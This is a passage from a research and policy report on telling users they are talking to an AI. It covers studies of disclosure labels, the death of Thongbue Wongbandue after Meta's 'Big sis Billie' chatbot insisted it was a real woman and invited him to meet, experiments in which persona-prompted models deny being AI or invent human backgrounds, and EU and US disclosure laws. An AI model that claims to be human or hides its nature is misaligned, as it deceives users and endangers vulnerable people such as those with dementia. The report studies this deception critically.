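which gives about 97 percent. Less prominent labels may do much worse. Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure By Design*, point to the small type in which Claude and Character.AI display theirs, and suggest that this may be a deliberate way to meet transparency rules without spoiling the experience. They also note that people pay less attention to such labels as they get used to them. A telephone call has no screen to put a label on.

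The label made practically no difference to how persuasive the chatbot was. The chatbot moved people's opinions by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without the label and 13.1 points with it. Showing people the chatbot's instructions cut the shift to 6.3 points. The likely explanation is that 98 to 99 percent of people in every group, including the one without a label, knew they had been talking to an AI. But they didn't know what it was trying to do unless they saw the instructions.

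The result might differ on a phone call, where many people don't realise the caller is a machine. The result also shows that someone can remember the word "AI" without drawing any conclusion from it. The label alone did not reliably make participants more aware that someone had tried to persuade them, but the instructions raised this awareness by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale. Children in the Nao robot experiments similarly changed their minds after hearing which capacities the robot lacked.

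People can also lose track of a notice within minutes. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) asked 931 people to rate relationship advice. They told one group that humans had written the advice and another that an AI had, and gave a third group no information. They repeated these instructions three times during a task that typically took nine minutes. At the end, 288 people failed a multiple-choice question about the content of the instructions.

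After Festor and colleagues excluded people who failed the question, 268 remained in the "AI" group, 218 in the "human" group and 155 in the group given no information. If each group started with about 310 people, roughly 14 percent of those told "AI" failed, compared with 30 percent of those told "human" and half of those told nothing. Some probably failed because they had never paid attention, rather than because they forgot. But the remaining participants' average age was 37, and someone with dementia would presumably find it harder to remember a notice for nine minutes.

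Even people who have just read a warning may not act on it. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) reports an experiment in which 669 writers received AI-written versions of their own paragraphs. Some writers had to acknowledge a pop-up warning before editing the AI version and again before choosing between the two versions. One of the warnings was that AI tends to make people's political opinions seem more extreme. Without a warning, writers edited 23.1 percent of the AI paragraphs and preferred 57.8 percent of them to their own. The warnings did not reliably change either figure.

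A writer may have heeded the warning by reading the paragraph carefully, and decided that it did say what she thought. To show that a warning failed, researchers would have to find writers who later regretted their choice.

### The death of Thongbue Wongbandue

Thongbue Wongbandue, known as Bue, was a 76-year-old former chef in New Jersey. Dupré reports in *Man Falls in Love With an AI Chatbot* that a stroke at 68 had left him with cognitive difficulties and forced him to retire. In 2025 he exchanged romantic messages with "Big sis Billie", a chatbot that Meta ran on Facebook Messenger. MWN Lifestyle traces this persona to "Billie", an AI character Meta promoted in 2023 with the television star Kendall Jenner.

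The chatbot repeatedly told Wongbandue that it was a real woman. One message read, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" According to IBTimes UK's *Who Is 'Big Sis Billie'?*, it invited him to an apartment in New York City, gave him a made-up address and door code, and asked whether to expect a kiss. On 25 March 2025 he set out to meet it, although his family pleaded with him to stay at home. He fell in a car park near Rutgers University's railway station, injuring his head and neck, and died three days later. His daughter found the messages afterwards. A Reuters investigation made the case public on 14 August, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1180* (2025).

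Reuters reported that Meta displayed the letters "AI" in small type beneath the persona's name and, at the top of the chat, a notice that AI generated the messages. The chatbot's first few messages pushed that notice off the screen.

Nobody knows whether Wongbandue noticed either label, understood it or later forgot it, but the messages show why he might not have believed it. A small "AI" label identified Billie as an AI, while Billie told him more than once, and in capitals, that it was real. His daughter told Reuters that he probably wouldn't have believed a woman was waiting for him in New York if the chatbot hadn't said it was real. She was judging after the event, but her view fits the transcript. A bigger label might have caught his eye, but he was fond of Billie and might still have believed the chatbot over the label.

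Reuters obtained Meta's internal standards for chatbot behaviour at the time and found no restriction on chatbots telling users they were real people or proposing to meet them. The standards also allowed romantic conversations with children, until Meta removed that passage after Reuters asked about it. Meta declined to comment on Wongbandue's death, according to IBTimes UK. A spokesperson said the persona was not Kendall Jenner and did not claim to be her, but the statement did not address the persona's claim to be a real woman.

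### Asking a machine whether it is human

A user who doubts a label, or never saw one, can ask the chatbot what it is. Whether this works depends heavily on the operator's instructions to the model.

Gausen and colleagues, most of them at Britain's AI Security Institute, asked six text models whether they were an AI, using 20 versions of the question. As plain assistants, most of the models admitted it almost every time. When the researchers gave them a simple persona, such as "You are female called Jane who is 20 years old", most admitted it less than half the time, even though the persona didn't tell them to lie. When explicitly ordered not to admit it, every model admitted it less than 1.5 percent of the time. When the researchers combined that order with an instruction to always disclose when asked, the rate was still below 25 percent.

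*RealityTest* (2026), a larger study from the same institute, took its questions from participants instead of researchers. The team described ambiguous conversations to 784 people in 49 countries and asked what they would say next to find out whether the other party was an AI. It then put the direct questions to 17 text models and six speech models playing roles such as a bank's customer service agent or a companion. The text models disclosed that they were AI between 8 and 92 percent of the time. The rate was 13 percent for GPT-4o and 86 percent for GPT-5.1, so a company can change this behaviour greatly between models.

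Two other studies used different kinds of persona. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a paper on romance scams, gave three commercial models a human persona and asked each whether it was an AI, using five versions of the question 20 times each. The models did not admit to being an AI in any of the 300 answers. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, Diep (2025) told 16 models that they were professionals such as neurosurgeons and asked how they had acquired their knowledge. Some described medical school and years of surgical training. Diep did not ask directly whether the models were AI, so these figures are not strictly comparable with those from the other studies.

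| Study | How the model was set up | Share of answers admitting to being an AI |
|---|---|---|
| *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, December 2025 | Human persona | 0% |
| Diep, first posted November 2025 | No persona, or a plain assistant | Over 99% |
| Diep, first posted November 2025 | Professional persona | 36% |
| Gausen and colleagues, March 2026 | Simple human persona | Under 50% in most text models |
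| Gausen and colleagues, March 2026 | Persona, and told not to say it is an AI | Under 1.5% in text |
| *RealityTest*, June 2026 | Role such as bank agent or companion | 8–92% in text, 10–57% in speech |
| *RealityTest*, June 2026 | Told never to say it is an AI (six best models) | 3–27% |

A model can adopt a persona and still disclose that it is an AI. When Diep added the sentence "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" to the neurosurgeon persona's instructions, the disclosure rate rose from 23 to 67 percent. A general instruction to prioritise honesty raised it only to 26 percent. One specific sentence can therefore make disclosure much more likely, but an operator who wants to deceive people can use the same method to reduce it just as much.

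In *RealityTest*, differences in how people phrased the question explained more of the variation in answers than differences between models did. Many people also don't ask at all. Participants were told to find out whether they were talking to an AI, but only 31 percent of their replies asked directly. Other replies asked about the other party's life, proposed a video call or tried to trip it up, and many made no clear attempt to find out.

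Direct questions were rarer in the scenarios about deception, including dating, where asking might offend a real person. The models were also less likely to disclose that they were AI in these scenarios. So someone like Wongbandue is less likely to ask and less likely to get a true answer.

Gausen and colleagues want developers to train models to admit to being an AI whenever a user asks, whatever the operator's instructions. They acknowledge that this can't help people who never think to ask. Their rule also has a gap that matters for people with dementia. A model must answer "Are you a human?" truthfully because they consider it a question about identity, but it may say yes to "Are you my girlfriend?" because they consider that a question about its role. By the same reasoning, a companion program could say yes when Margaret asks, "Are you my daughter?" Unlike a user who enjoys role-play,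 Margaret would take that answer literally.

### Does a reply feel less caring if it comes from an AI?

Telling people that an AI wrote a sympathetic reply can make it feel less sympathetic. Neuroscience News' *People Prefer Human Empathy, Even When AI Says the Same Thing* quotes the summary of nine studies in which 6,282 participants received AI-written replies about their own emotional situations. Participants rated the replies labeled as human more empathic than those labeled as AI.

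*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025) also found that participants who believed AI had helped with a supposedly human reply felt less empathy and support from it, even though nobody had told them so. The effects came mainly from replies that emphasised caring and sharing feelings. This makes sense, because an expression of sympathy is worth less if nobody feels it, while good advice is useful whoever gives it.

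Festor and colleagues found much weaker effects. Participants rated how motivated the author seemed to be to engage with the other person's feelings on a five-point scale. AI-written advice averaged 4.32 when labelled as human and 4.13 when labelled as AI. Its ratings for how much the author seemed to share the person's emotions averaged 3.34 and 3.23. Neither difference was statistically reliable. The text mattered more, since participants rated the AI's advice above the human advice on motivation regardless of the label. But they were judging advice to somebody else about a possible break-up, and may have cared less about whether its author felt anything.

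Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also measured how warmly people felt towards their chatbot. The label made no meaningful difference, and they could rule out an effect larger than 5.2 points on a 100-point scale. Their participants already knew the chatbot was an AI, so the label could not have reduced any warmth that came from believing it was human.

This probably explains much of the disagreement. The nine studies compared people who thought a human had replied with people who thought an AI had, so they are a good guide to what might have happened if someone like Wongbandue, who believed he was talking to a woman, had learned that she was a program. But someone who installed Replika herself already knows that its sympathy comes from a machine, and the studies can't show whether telling her again would make its replies feel less caring.

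### The argument against reminders

Some laws now require companion chatbots to repeat the notice during use, in New York at least every three hours. The idea is that people will become less dependent on a companion if they keep hearing that it isn't human. In an opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026, the American researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued that this idea lacks evidence and that reminders might do harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their case, which has three main premises:

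- Most people who use companion chatbots already know that these are not human, and become attached to them anyway.
- A reminder may encourage users to confide more, which would deepen the attachment and expose private information.
- A reminder may make isolated people more distressed.

The best-supported premise is that users already know they are talking to an AI. Interviewed in *Should chatbots remind you that they're not real?* (Kokal, 2026), Laestadius describes their earlier study of Replika users, who formed friendships and romances with Replika while fully aware that it was a chatbot. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) likewise found that users gave these conversations emotional significance despite knowing that they were artificial.

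*RealityTest* offers weaker support. It collected 356 reports, from a British survey and from Reddit, of people being unsure whether they were dealing with an AI. Of these, 277 involved customer service and only seven involved companions or AI therapy. However, far more people deal with customer service than with companion chatbots, and someone who is wrongly certain that his companion is a woman would not report being unsure.

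Laestadius herself points out that a person can know a chatbot isn't human and still feel that it is "a bit sentient". New York requires reminders that the companion isn't human and can't feel human emotion. For someone who thinks her chatbot has feelings, the part about emotion adds something she doesn't already believe. She may not accept it, and nobody seems to have tested whether hearing it every three hours would change her mind.

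According to Campos-Castillo, people confide in chatbots partly because they believe a machine won't judge them or gossip about them. On this premise, a reminder that the chatbot is a machine would bring that belief to mind and lead them to confide more. Decades of research on relationships suggest that confiding then strengthens attachment. *How to signal chatbots aren't human* (Higley, 2026) also reports Campos-Castillo's concern that companion platforms do not have therapists' legal duties of confidentiality. A man who tells a chatbot about his drinking may therefore have less protection than he thinks.

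The weak step is the middle one, which is a prediction, and some evidence points against it. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* describes research in which people opened up more to a chatbot that had a human name and introduced itself as human, even when they suspected it was a bot. The effects were modest, and the study tested how a chatbot introduced itself. A reminder during a long relationship may work differently. People might also tell a supposed human more about their day but keep their most shameful secrets for a machine.

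The premise about distress is based on what researchers call a bittersweet paradox, in which people get comfort from a chatbot but are sad about where it comes from. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a participant told researchers, "I feel really sad that I'm venting to an AI", because it felt like having no one else. Knowing that they are talking to an AI can therefore hurt people, but this participant seems to have felt sad without a reminder, so the example doesn't show that a reminder would make it hurt more.

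Taenyun Kim, a doctoral student who studies chatbots, told The State News (*AI companion chatbots regulations are being reevaluated as they expand*, 2026) that a reminder would make him feel "miserable" and lonelier than before, even though it would only repeat what he knew. He was imagining his reaction, but he explains how a reminder could harm someone who already knows they are talking to an AI. People can know something without having it in mind, he argues, and a notice can force them to think about it at a bad moment. By the same logic, a notice at a good moment could also prompt someone to ring a friend.

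Laestadius also says that some Replika users described feeling suicidal when the chatbot behaved so strangely that it broke the illusion. A companion that suddenly changes character may be much more upsetting than a line of text at the edge of the screen, so this evidence applies best to reminders that the character itself delivers. The researchers worry most that a vulnerable person who hears that the companion is not part of this reality might think of suicide as a way to join it. They cite a final message from a young person who died. One message can't show how often this might happen or whether a reminder would contribute to it, but it is a good reason to test the wording and timing of reminders carefully.

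Laestadius and Campos-Castillo do not object to disclosure itself. Laestadius says a chatbot should never lie about being an AI and that its marketing should leave no doubt. Both accept that reminders may be useful in some contexts, and they want research on when to send them and when to pause them, for example while a user is talking about being lonely.

### Users who don't know or have forgotten

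One argument for reminders is that some users still need to be told they are talking to an AI. In UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), researchers who studied dependence on chatbots say that some users don't know chatbots aren't real, and that reminders within the chat could help. *RealityTest* also warns that people who knowingly use an AI companion may become less aware over time that it is an AI. Someone with dementia may understand a notice and forget it within hours.

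The two sides are largely talking about different users, but all of them get the same reminder. Nobody has good estimates of how many people a reminder would help or hurt, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 1,000 people use a companion chatbot and 20 think it is a person. A reminder that corrected half of the 20 would help ten people. If it also upset one in a hundred of the other 980, it would hurt about ten. The choice would then depend on how serious the effects were, and being sad for an evening is much less serious than travelling to meet someone who doesn't exist.

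A reminder also has to reach the people it is meant for. Reuters put Wongbandue's whole exchange with Big sis Billie at about a thousand words, so a notice after every three hours of use might never have appeared. If it had, he would still have had to believe it over the chatbot's claim to be real.

No randomised trial seems to have tested repeated reminders on people who use companion chatbots. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr kept their banner on the screen throughout, but only for a short chat about policy. Festor and colleagues repeated their label three times, but to people who were reading advice and had no relationship with its author. Neither experiment measured dependence, confiding or loneliness. Proposals for making machines seem less human often go untested. *Dehumanizing Machines* (2025) found 11 papers that proposed changes to what the machines write, and only five of those papers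 had tested whether the changes worked.

Some legislators expect reminders to reduce dependence and some researchers expect them to increase distress, but both predictions are still untested. Laestadius explains that a trial would be difficult because the people who matter most are those who turn to a chatbot in an emotional crisis. Researchers can't easily recreate such a crisis in a laboratory, and ethics committees would be reluctant to let them try. Chatbot companies already hold records of these conversations, and she would like them to share the data with outside researchers and commit in advance to publishing the results, whatever they are.

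## Whose understanding the disclosure laws assume

A law that requires companies to tell people they are talking to a machine has to settle who must be told. Legislators can require a notice in every case, only when an ordinary adult would mistake the machine for a person, or whenever anyone might. The European Union, New York and California have chosen differently. Someone like Margaret, the 84-year-old who asks her companion program whether it is her daughter, would get several notices under some of these laws and possibly none under others.

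### The EU's average person

The disclosure rules in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Under Article 50(1), providers of AI systems that interact directly with people must design them so that people learn they are dealing with an AI. Providers are the companies that develop the systems or sell them under their own name. Breaking the rules can cost a company up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover.

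A provider doesn't have to tell users they are dealing with a machine if this would be obvious, in the circumstances, to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". The standard comes from EU consumer law, which calls this hypothetical person the average consumer.

A disclosure rule based on the average user can overlook a minority. Suppose 95 of every 100 people who use a chatbot realise at once that it is a machine, and five do not. The provider could leave out the notice because the average user finds this obvious, and the five who needed a notice would not get one.

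The European Commission (2026) published guidelines in July that largely close this gap. They tell providers to consider an average member of the system's likely audience, and to expect less of that person if the audience probably includes children, older people or people with disabilities. This alone would not help the five, because so few people barely change an average. But the guidelines also say that the exception "cannot be relied upon" if the general public can use the system and some vulnerable users would find it less obvious that they are dealing with a machine. On this reading, almost every consumer chatbot needs a notice.

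That rule was added late. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations*, released for consultation in May, lowered the expectations for mixed audiences but still let providers use the exception. The draft also treated all computer-controlled video game characters as obviously artificial. The final version does so only for single-player games in which the character's nature is obvious to every user, including vulnerable ones.

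The final guidelines apply the rule inconsistently. They list AI in home appliances as obvious if it only helps people operate the appliance, although young children and people with dementia live with these appliances too. The Commission may have thought that mistaking an appliance for a person would do little harm.

A robot pet that closely resembles a real animal does not count as obviously AI, so its provider must disclose what it is. This duty would cover the robot cats in the Swedish care homes only if they contain AI. Those cats meow or purr when someone presses a sensor, and the guidelines exclude simple automatic responses that involve no AI. Article 50(1) also binds the provider, not the care home, so it would not stop a care worker from telling a resident that the cat is hungry.

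The exception depends only on whether people can tell that they are dealing with a machine. AKOS's *Interaktivni sistemi UI, ki so v neposredni interakciji s fizičnimi osebami*, guidance from Slovenia's communications regulator, gives a dancing robot with visible mechanical parts as an example of an obvious machine. The children who danced with a robotic arm recognised it as a robot, so they would have learned nothing new from a notice that it was one, but some still thought it had human-like thoughts.

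### What the European notice has to do

Where a notice is necessary, the European Commission does not accept one that people can easily overlook, such as a label in small type, or one that appears only in the terms and conditions. Calling the program an "assistant" is too vague. On the telephone, the system should say at the start that it is an AI, and a distinctive tone alone is not enough. An AI agent that makes bookings or purchases must also say whom it is acting for. The retired teacher who took a call about a missed delivery would therefore learn that the friendly young man was a machine and which company it was calling for.

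Under the guidelines, a provider that can foresee vulnerable users should also adapt the notice to ensure their "full understanding". No provider could make a four-year-old fully understand a notice, so regulators will presumably look for a reasonable attempt. Notices for children should also come gradually over time, to help them remember. The guidelines give no similar advice for adults with memory loss, who may need it more.

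For most products, one prominent notice before a person's first interaction is probably enough. The guidelines say that periodic reminders are "likely to be necessary" in riskier cases, whereas the draft said only that they "may be necessary". These cases include systems that interact with vulnerable people, AI companions and other products that encourage emotional attachment, and conversations in which users may be in distress, whatever their age or health. The widow who talks to a chatbot every night would qualify because of the product she uses, whether or not anyone classed her as vulnerable. The guidelines don't say how often the reminders should appear.

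Providers must also make sure that a system discloses what it is when a user asks or seems confused about it during the conversation. The draft had only encouraged this. Margaret's question, "Are you my daughter?", seems to show such confusion. If so, this requirement would close the gap in the rule that Gausen and colleagues proposed.

This duty may be the most useful part of the guidelines for people with dementia, because it depends on what a person says, not on her age or diagnosis. But it will be hard to apply, because a user who enjoys role-play might ask a chatbot the same question in fun, and a confused person may never say anything that reveals her mistake. Viviane, for example, never asked what her robot cat was, even though she invited it to sleep in her bed.

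Courts may not agree with the Commission. According to the draft, the guidelines are non-binding and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. A company could argue that the Act exempts whatever is obvious to a reasonably observant person, and that the Commission has replaced that standard with what is obvious to the most easily confused member of the public. The Commission could reply that, under a recital in the Act's explanatory preamble, providers are to take account of people who are vulnerable because of age or disability.

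The guidelines probably apply now. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) said in July that they would apply only after formal adoption, once translations were ready. The Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), a web page last updated on 5 November, describes them as adopted and offers them in 23 languages.

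### A wider audience for deepfakes

Article 50(4) requires anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake to disclose that it is artificial. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered images, sound or video that closely resemble something real, such as a person or a place, and "would falsely appear to a person" to be genuine or true. The definition does not require that person to be well-informed or observant.

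The European Commission concludes that the average person is the wrong test for whether content is a deepfake. If the foreseeable audience includes children, older people or others who know little about AI, it may be enough that the content would mislead them. In the example of 100 people, a video could count as a deepfake because of the five who were mistaken, even if the other 95 were not misled.

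A clinic that posts a video of an AI-generated doctor must therefore consider its most easily misled viewers. If the clinic's supplier offers the same doctor as a chatbot, the legal test starts with an average user, although the rule about vulnerable users should usually lead to the same result. The difference comes from the wording of the Act, not from any finding that people are better at recognising a machine in conversation than on video.

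The wider test has limits too. The clinic need only consider the audience it could reasonably foresee, not everyone who might see the video after other people have shared it. Someone who makes a deepfake for purely personal purposes has no duty to label it, so a grandson could send his grandmother an unlabelled video of her late husband talking.

### Every user in New York, a reasonable one in California

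New York's law, which has applied since 5 November 2025, requires disclosure whether or not anyone would be misled. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025), the operator of an AI companion must give every user a clear and conspicuous notice at the beginning of an interaction, though not more than once a day. For "continuing" interactions, the operator must also give one at least every three hours. The notice can be spoken or written.

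The notice only has to say that the user "is not communicating with a human". Some accounts of the law add that it must say the companion chatbot can't feel human emotion, but the published section contains no such requirement. A user who already knows that her chatbot isn't human but thinks it has feelings would learn nothing from the notice.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) is narrower. It requires a notice for adults only if "a reasonable person" would be misled into thinking that a companion chatbot was human, and it doesn't specify how often the operator must repeat this notice.

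Whether a reasonable person would be misled depends on what she knew beforehand. Judges in the three-party Turing test usually picked GPT-4.5 as the human when it was prompted to adopt a persona, so a reasonable person who met such a chatbot without warning could easily mistake it for a person. But someone who installs an app advertised as an AI companion already knows it is an AI. The operator could argue that it therefore owes its adult users no notice, even those who later forget they are talking to an AI.

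In California, an operator that knows a user is a minor must disclose that the user is talking to an AI, whether or not a reasonable person would be misled. By default, it must also remind the minor at least every three hours during a continuing interaction that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. A person harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

### The laws of 2026

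Other states soon followed. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you*, counted 11 states with chatbot laws as of June 2026. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) says that 12 states passed such laws in 2026, but it names the same 11. Two of those, California and New York, had passed their laws in 2025, so nine passed them in 2026. In June, a bill in Hawaii was awaiting the governor's signature, and Arizona's governor had just vetoed one.

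The states differ in whom operators must remind and how often, as MultiState describes:

| Reminders during continued use | States |
|---|---|
| Every three hours for all users | Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York, Rhode Island |
| Every three hours for minors only | California, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon |
| Every three hours for adults and every hour for minors | Connecticut, Washington |

Several of these laws have not taken effect yet. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists starting dates for six states. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, Oregon's and Washington's start on 1 January 2027, and Idaho's and Nebraska's start on 1 July 2027. Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) confirms the Oregon and Washington dates. Washington's hourly reminders for minors are therefore not yet compulsory.

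Sources give different effective dates for Connecticut's law. Metaverse Law's *AI Companion Chatbot Regulations* gives 1 October 2026, while Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), citing the law firm DLA Piper, gives 1 January 2027 for the provisions on AI companions. Different parts of the law start at different times, so both dates may be right, and the later one is more likely to apply to the reminders.

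More laws may follow. The New York State Senate bill *An Act to amend the general business law* would ban companion features considered unsafe for minors. IAPP's *A view from DC* mentions federal proposals to restrict chatbots, but in June MultiState described comprehensive federal AI legislation as stalled.

### Six half-hour conversations

Suppose someone talks to a companion chatbot for half an hour six times in one day, with an hour between sessions, for a total of three hours. The number of notices she must get depends on when an interaction ends, which neither New York's law nor California's defines.

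There are at least three ways to count the three hours. If each conversation is a separate interaction, none comes close to three hours. If the whole day is one continuing interaction and only the time spent talking counts, she reaches three hours just as she says goodbye. If the clock also runs between conversations, three-hour reminders are due at 12:00 and 15:00.

Under New York's law, she must therefore get one, two or three notices, depending on the reading. On the first reading, the day has six beginnings, but the operator has to give the opening notice only once a day, so one notice is enough. On the others, she gets the opening notice and one or two reminders.

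The table gives the minimum for her first day with the chatbot under several rules, assuming that a reminder due while the chatbot is closed appears when she next opens it.

| Rule | Six separate interactions | One interaction, talking time only | One interaction, clock keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, any user | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| California, adult, if no reasonable person would be misled | 0 | 0 | 0 |
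| California, known minor | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Connecticut and Washington, adult, reminders only | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Connecticut and Washington, minor, reminders only | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| EU guidelines, opening notices only | 6 | 1 | 1 |

On later days, California's numbers for a known minor could fall to zero, one and two, because the law doesn't explicitly require the operator to repeat the initial disclosure.

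The first column is probably closest to what the American laws mean. New York's definition of an AI companion, in *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700*, mentions "prior interactions or user sessions", which suggests that an interaction is something like a session. California's definition refers to a relationship "across multiple interactions", so one interaction must be shorter than a relationship. On this reading, a 13-year-old in Washington could talk to a chatbot for three hours a day without getting any of the hourly reminders.

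Splitting a conversation over several visits also reduces the number of notices in New York. Someone who talked for three hours without a break would get two, one at the start and one at the three-hour mark. Someone who spread the same three hours over six visits might get only one, at 9:00, and still be talking at 17:00. For a person with dementia, the time since the last notice probably matters more than how long she has spent talking, so the law gives her less help when she is more likely to have forgotten.

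The European guidelines have the opposite effect. They call for a notice at least once at the start of each interactive session, so six short sessions would mean six notices. But this is hard to reconcile with their statement that a single notice before the first interaction is usually enough, which could mean one notice ever. Either way, a companion provider should add reminders, but it has to choose the interval itself.

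In a messaging app, it is even harder to say when an interaction ends. Thongbue Wongbandue talked to "Big sis Billie" on Facebook Messenger, where a person can leave a message unanswered for hours and then carry on in the same thread. Legislators could avoid the problem by counting time from the last notice and requiring a new one when the user returns after the interval has passed. The third column shows the numbers this rule would produce. Nobody has properly tested whether the extra reminders would help.

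### Adults without a category

The American laws have a category for minors but none for adults with cognitive impairment. From January, a 15-year-old in Washington who can explain how a language model works should get a reminder every hour in a long conversation. Margaret, who forgets within minutes, would get one every three hours, like any other adult.

In California she might get no disclosure. The law requires one if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human, and if her daughter Helen had installed a clearly advertised AI companion on her tablet, the operator could argue that no reasonable person would be misled. A court might consider that the product's users included people with dementia, but the law doesn't require it to. California also requires operators to warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors, but it requires no similar warning about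 adults.

A legal category of "known impaired adults" would require operators to find out who has dementia. Many people with dementia are undiagnosed or would not want to share their diagnosis with a chatbot company. A diagnosis is also a poor guide to what a particular person will remember. New York avoids this problem by requiring the same notices for everyone, including many people who don't need them. The European duty to respond to signs of confusion seems better targeted, if systems can recognise those signs reliably.

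California's extra duties for minors apply only when the operator knows the user is a minor, so a six-year-old who uses his mother's account may count as an adult. According to MultiState, some other states also protect users the operator should reasonably believe to be minors, and some apply certain restrictions to everyone to avoid checking ages.

MultiState reports that most of the 11 states require operators to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from making certain statements to minors, including claims to be human or sentient. Wongbandue was 76, so a rule limited to minors would not have covered him. He also lived in New Jersey, which was not one of the 11 states, and died before any of these laws took effect.

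### Products outside the law

Most of the state laws cover only products whose main purpose is companionship. New York and California exempt bots that companies use only for customer service. Yet most of the reports in *RealityTest* from people unsure whether they were dealing with an AI involved customer service, so the companion laws leave out the setting where this uncertainty was most common. The retired teacher's delivery call would fall outside them, although other laws might require a notice. The European rules cover such calls.

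New York also exempts systems that companies design and market mainly for efficiency, research or technical assistance. A general chatbot sold as a work tool could qualify, even if a lonely man confides in it every evening. The company would then not have to give him a notice.

California exempts some stand-alone smart speakers, but only if they don't sustain a relationship or produce replies "likely to elicit emotional responses in the user". It is unclear whether "the user" means an average user or the person actually using the speaker. A four-year-old who thinks a kitchen speaker gets bored at night might feel sorry for it even when it gives a weather forecast, which would leave most adults unmoved.

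Robot pets such as PARO fall outside both laws because they can't hold a conversation. California's definition of a companion chatbot requires a natural language interface, and New York's requires an ongoing dialogue about personal matters. A robot cat that only purrs meets neither requirement, even if the person holding it believes it is alive.

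## Disclosure designs for each group, and how to test them

The companion laws of New York and California require every notice to tell the user much the same thing, that they are talking to an AI or that they are not talking to a human. The retired teacher needed to hear that when she took the call about a missed delivery. A five-year-old also has to learn what a machine can't do. Margaret needs a cue that remains after she has forgotten the notice. The widow already knows she is talking to an AI and needs help acting on that knowledge.

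The table matches the main design options to these problems. "Tested" means an experiment compared people with and without the design, "inferred" means the evidence concerns something similar, and "proposed" means the case for the design rests on argument.

| Design | Step it should help | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken notice at the start of a call | Detection | Inferred from written labels |
| Voice that sounds artificial throughout | Detection and retention | Proposed |
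| No human persona or life story | Detection | Tested in written chats with adults |
| Telling a child what the machine can't do | Understanding | Tested at ages 8 to 10, inferred at 5 |
| Asking users to say back what they heard | Understanding | Proposed |
| Visibly mechanical body | Retention | Inferred from observations in dementia care |
| Picture card beside the machine | Retention | Proposed |
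| Briefing a parent or carer | Understanding and retention | Inferred from observations of play and care |
| Holding back a reminder during distress | Acting on the knowledge | Proposed |

### A hospital call to a 75-year-old

Dora, a voice agent made by the British company Ufonia, phones patients after cataract surgery to ask how their eyes are recovering. *Investigating the Impact of Automation on the Health Care Workforce*, the plan for a study of Dora, describes a call in which Dora greets the patient, confirms the patient's identity, asks the clinical questions and then takes the patient's questions. The greeting should disclose that Dora is an AI, because otherwise patients may give their date of birth to something they take for a nurse.

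Such a call could open with, "Hello, this is the eye clinic at the Royal Hospital. I'm a computer, not a person. A nurse will read your answers, and you can ask for a nurse at any time." The agent should then pause, and repeat the message if the patient asks. If she asks whether it is human, it should say, "No, I'm a computer. Shall I ask a nurse to ring you?" Patients who tried Dora in tests at the University of Surrey wanted the option of speaking to a clinician.

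Jokes and coyness in a disclosure are risky. Healthcare in Europe reports that one health chatbot invited patients to "chat to me as if I am a real person", and many of them found this suspicious.

Some people will hang up if a call opens by saying it is from a machine. In *Multilingual Voice AI for Postoperative Cataract Follow-Up in Turkish Speaking Patients* (Sevgi, Ong and colleagues, 2026), seven Turkish-speaking adults in London discussed a recorded call from Dora. One said that when a machine rang and spoke English, "I just put the phone down". The group wanted the hospital to announce the call beforehand and the machine to prove where it was calling from. One participant said, "If the machine gives me my hospital number, then I'll speak." A letter could therefore name the day of the call, explain that a computer will make it, and give a code that the computer will read out.

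The clinic shouldn't tell her children by default. Several people in the group relied on relatives to interpret for them and wanted to discuss their health in private.

The agent could also ask her to say back what she has understood, as clinicians often do with instructions about medicines. Asking "Just to check that I was clear, who are you speaking to?" would show whether she had missed the notice. It would also lengthen every call and might sound like a memory test, so it is better kept for calls where a mistake would do serious harm, such as a call that changes a prescription.

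### Should the voice sound artificial?

An artificial-sounding voice lasts for the whole call, unlike a spoken notice, which is over in seconds. In Schneier on Security's *AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic*, Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan proposed in 2025 that all talking machines should use a ring modulator, the device behind the Daleks' voices in *Doctor Who*. A ring modulator multiplies the voice by a steady low tone. If the tone is 30 Hz, each frequency in the voice produces two new ones, 30 Hz below and 30 Hz above it, so a 1,000 Hz component produces 970 and 1,030 Hz. They suggest mixing this effect into the ordinary voice at a strength of at least 20 percent, with a tone between 30 and 80 Hz.

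The ring modulation cue would work in any language and on a clip as short as a second. It might also suit older listeners, because Herrmann and Cui linked older people's difficulty with AI voices to prosody, and ring modulation changes the texture of a voice, not its melody. This is a guess that still needs to be tested on people over 70.

Schneier and Raghavan say that the effect leaves speech intelligible, but some readers who played their samples disagreed. One with imperfect hearing found the strongest sample almost too garbled to understand, and others found the sound grating or painful. These few blog comments are weak evidence, but poor hearing is common at 75, and mishearing "two drops" as "ten drops" is worse for a patient than not knowing whether the caller is an AI.

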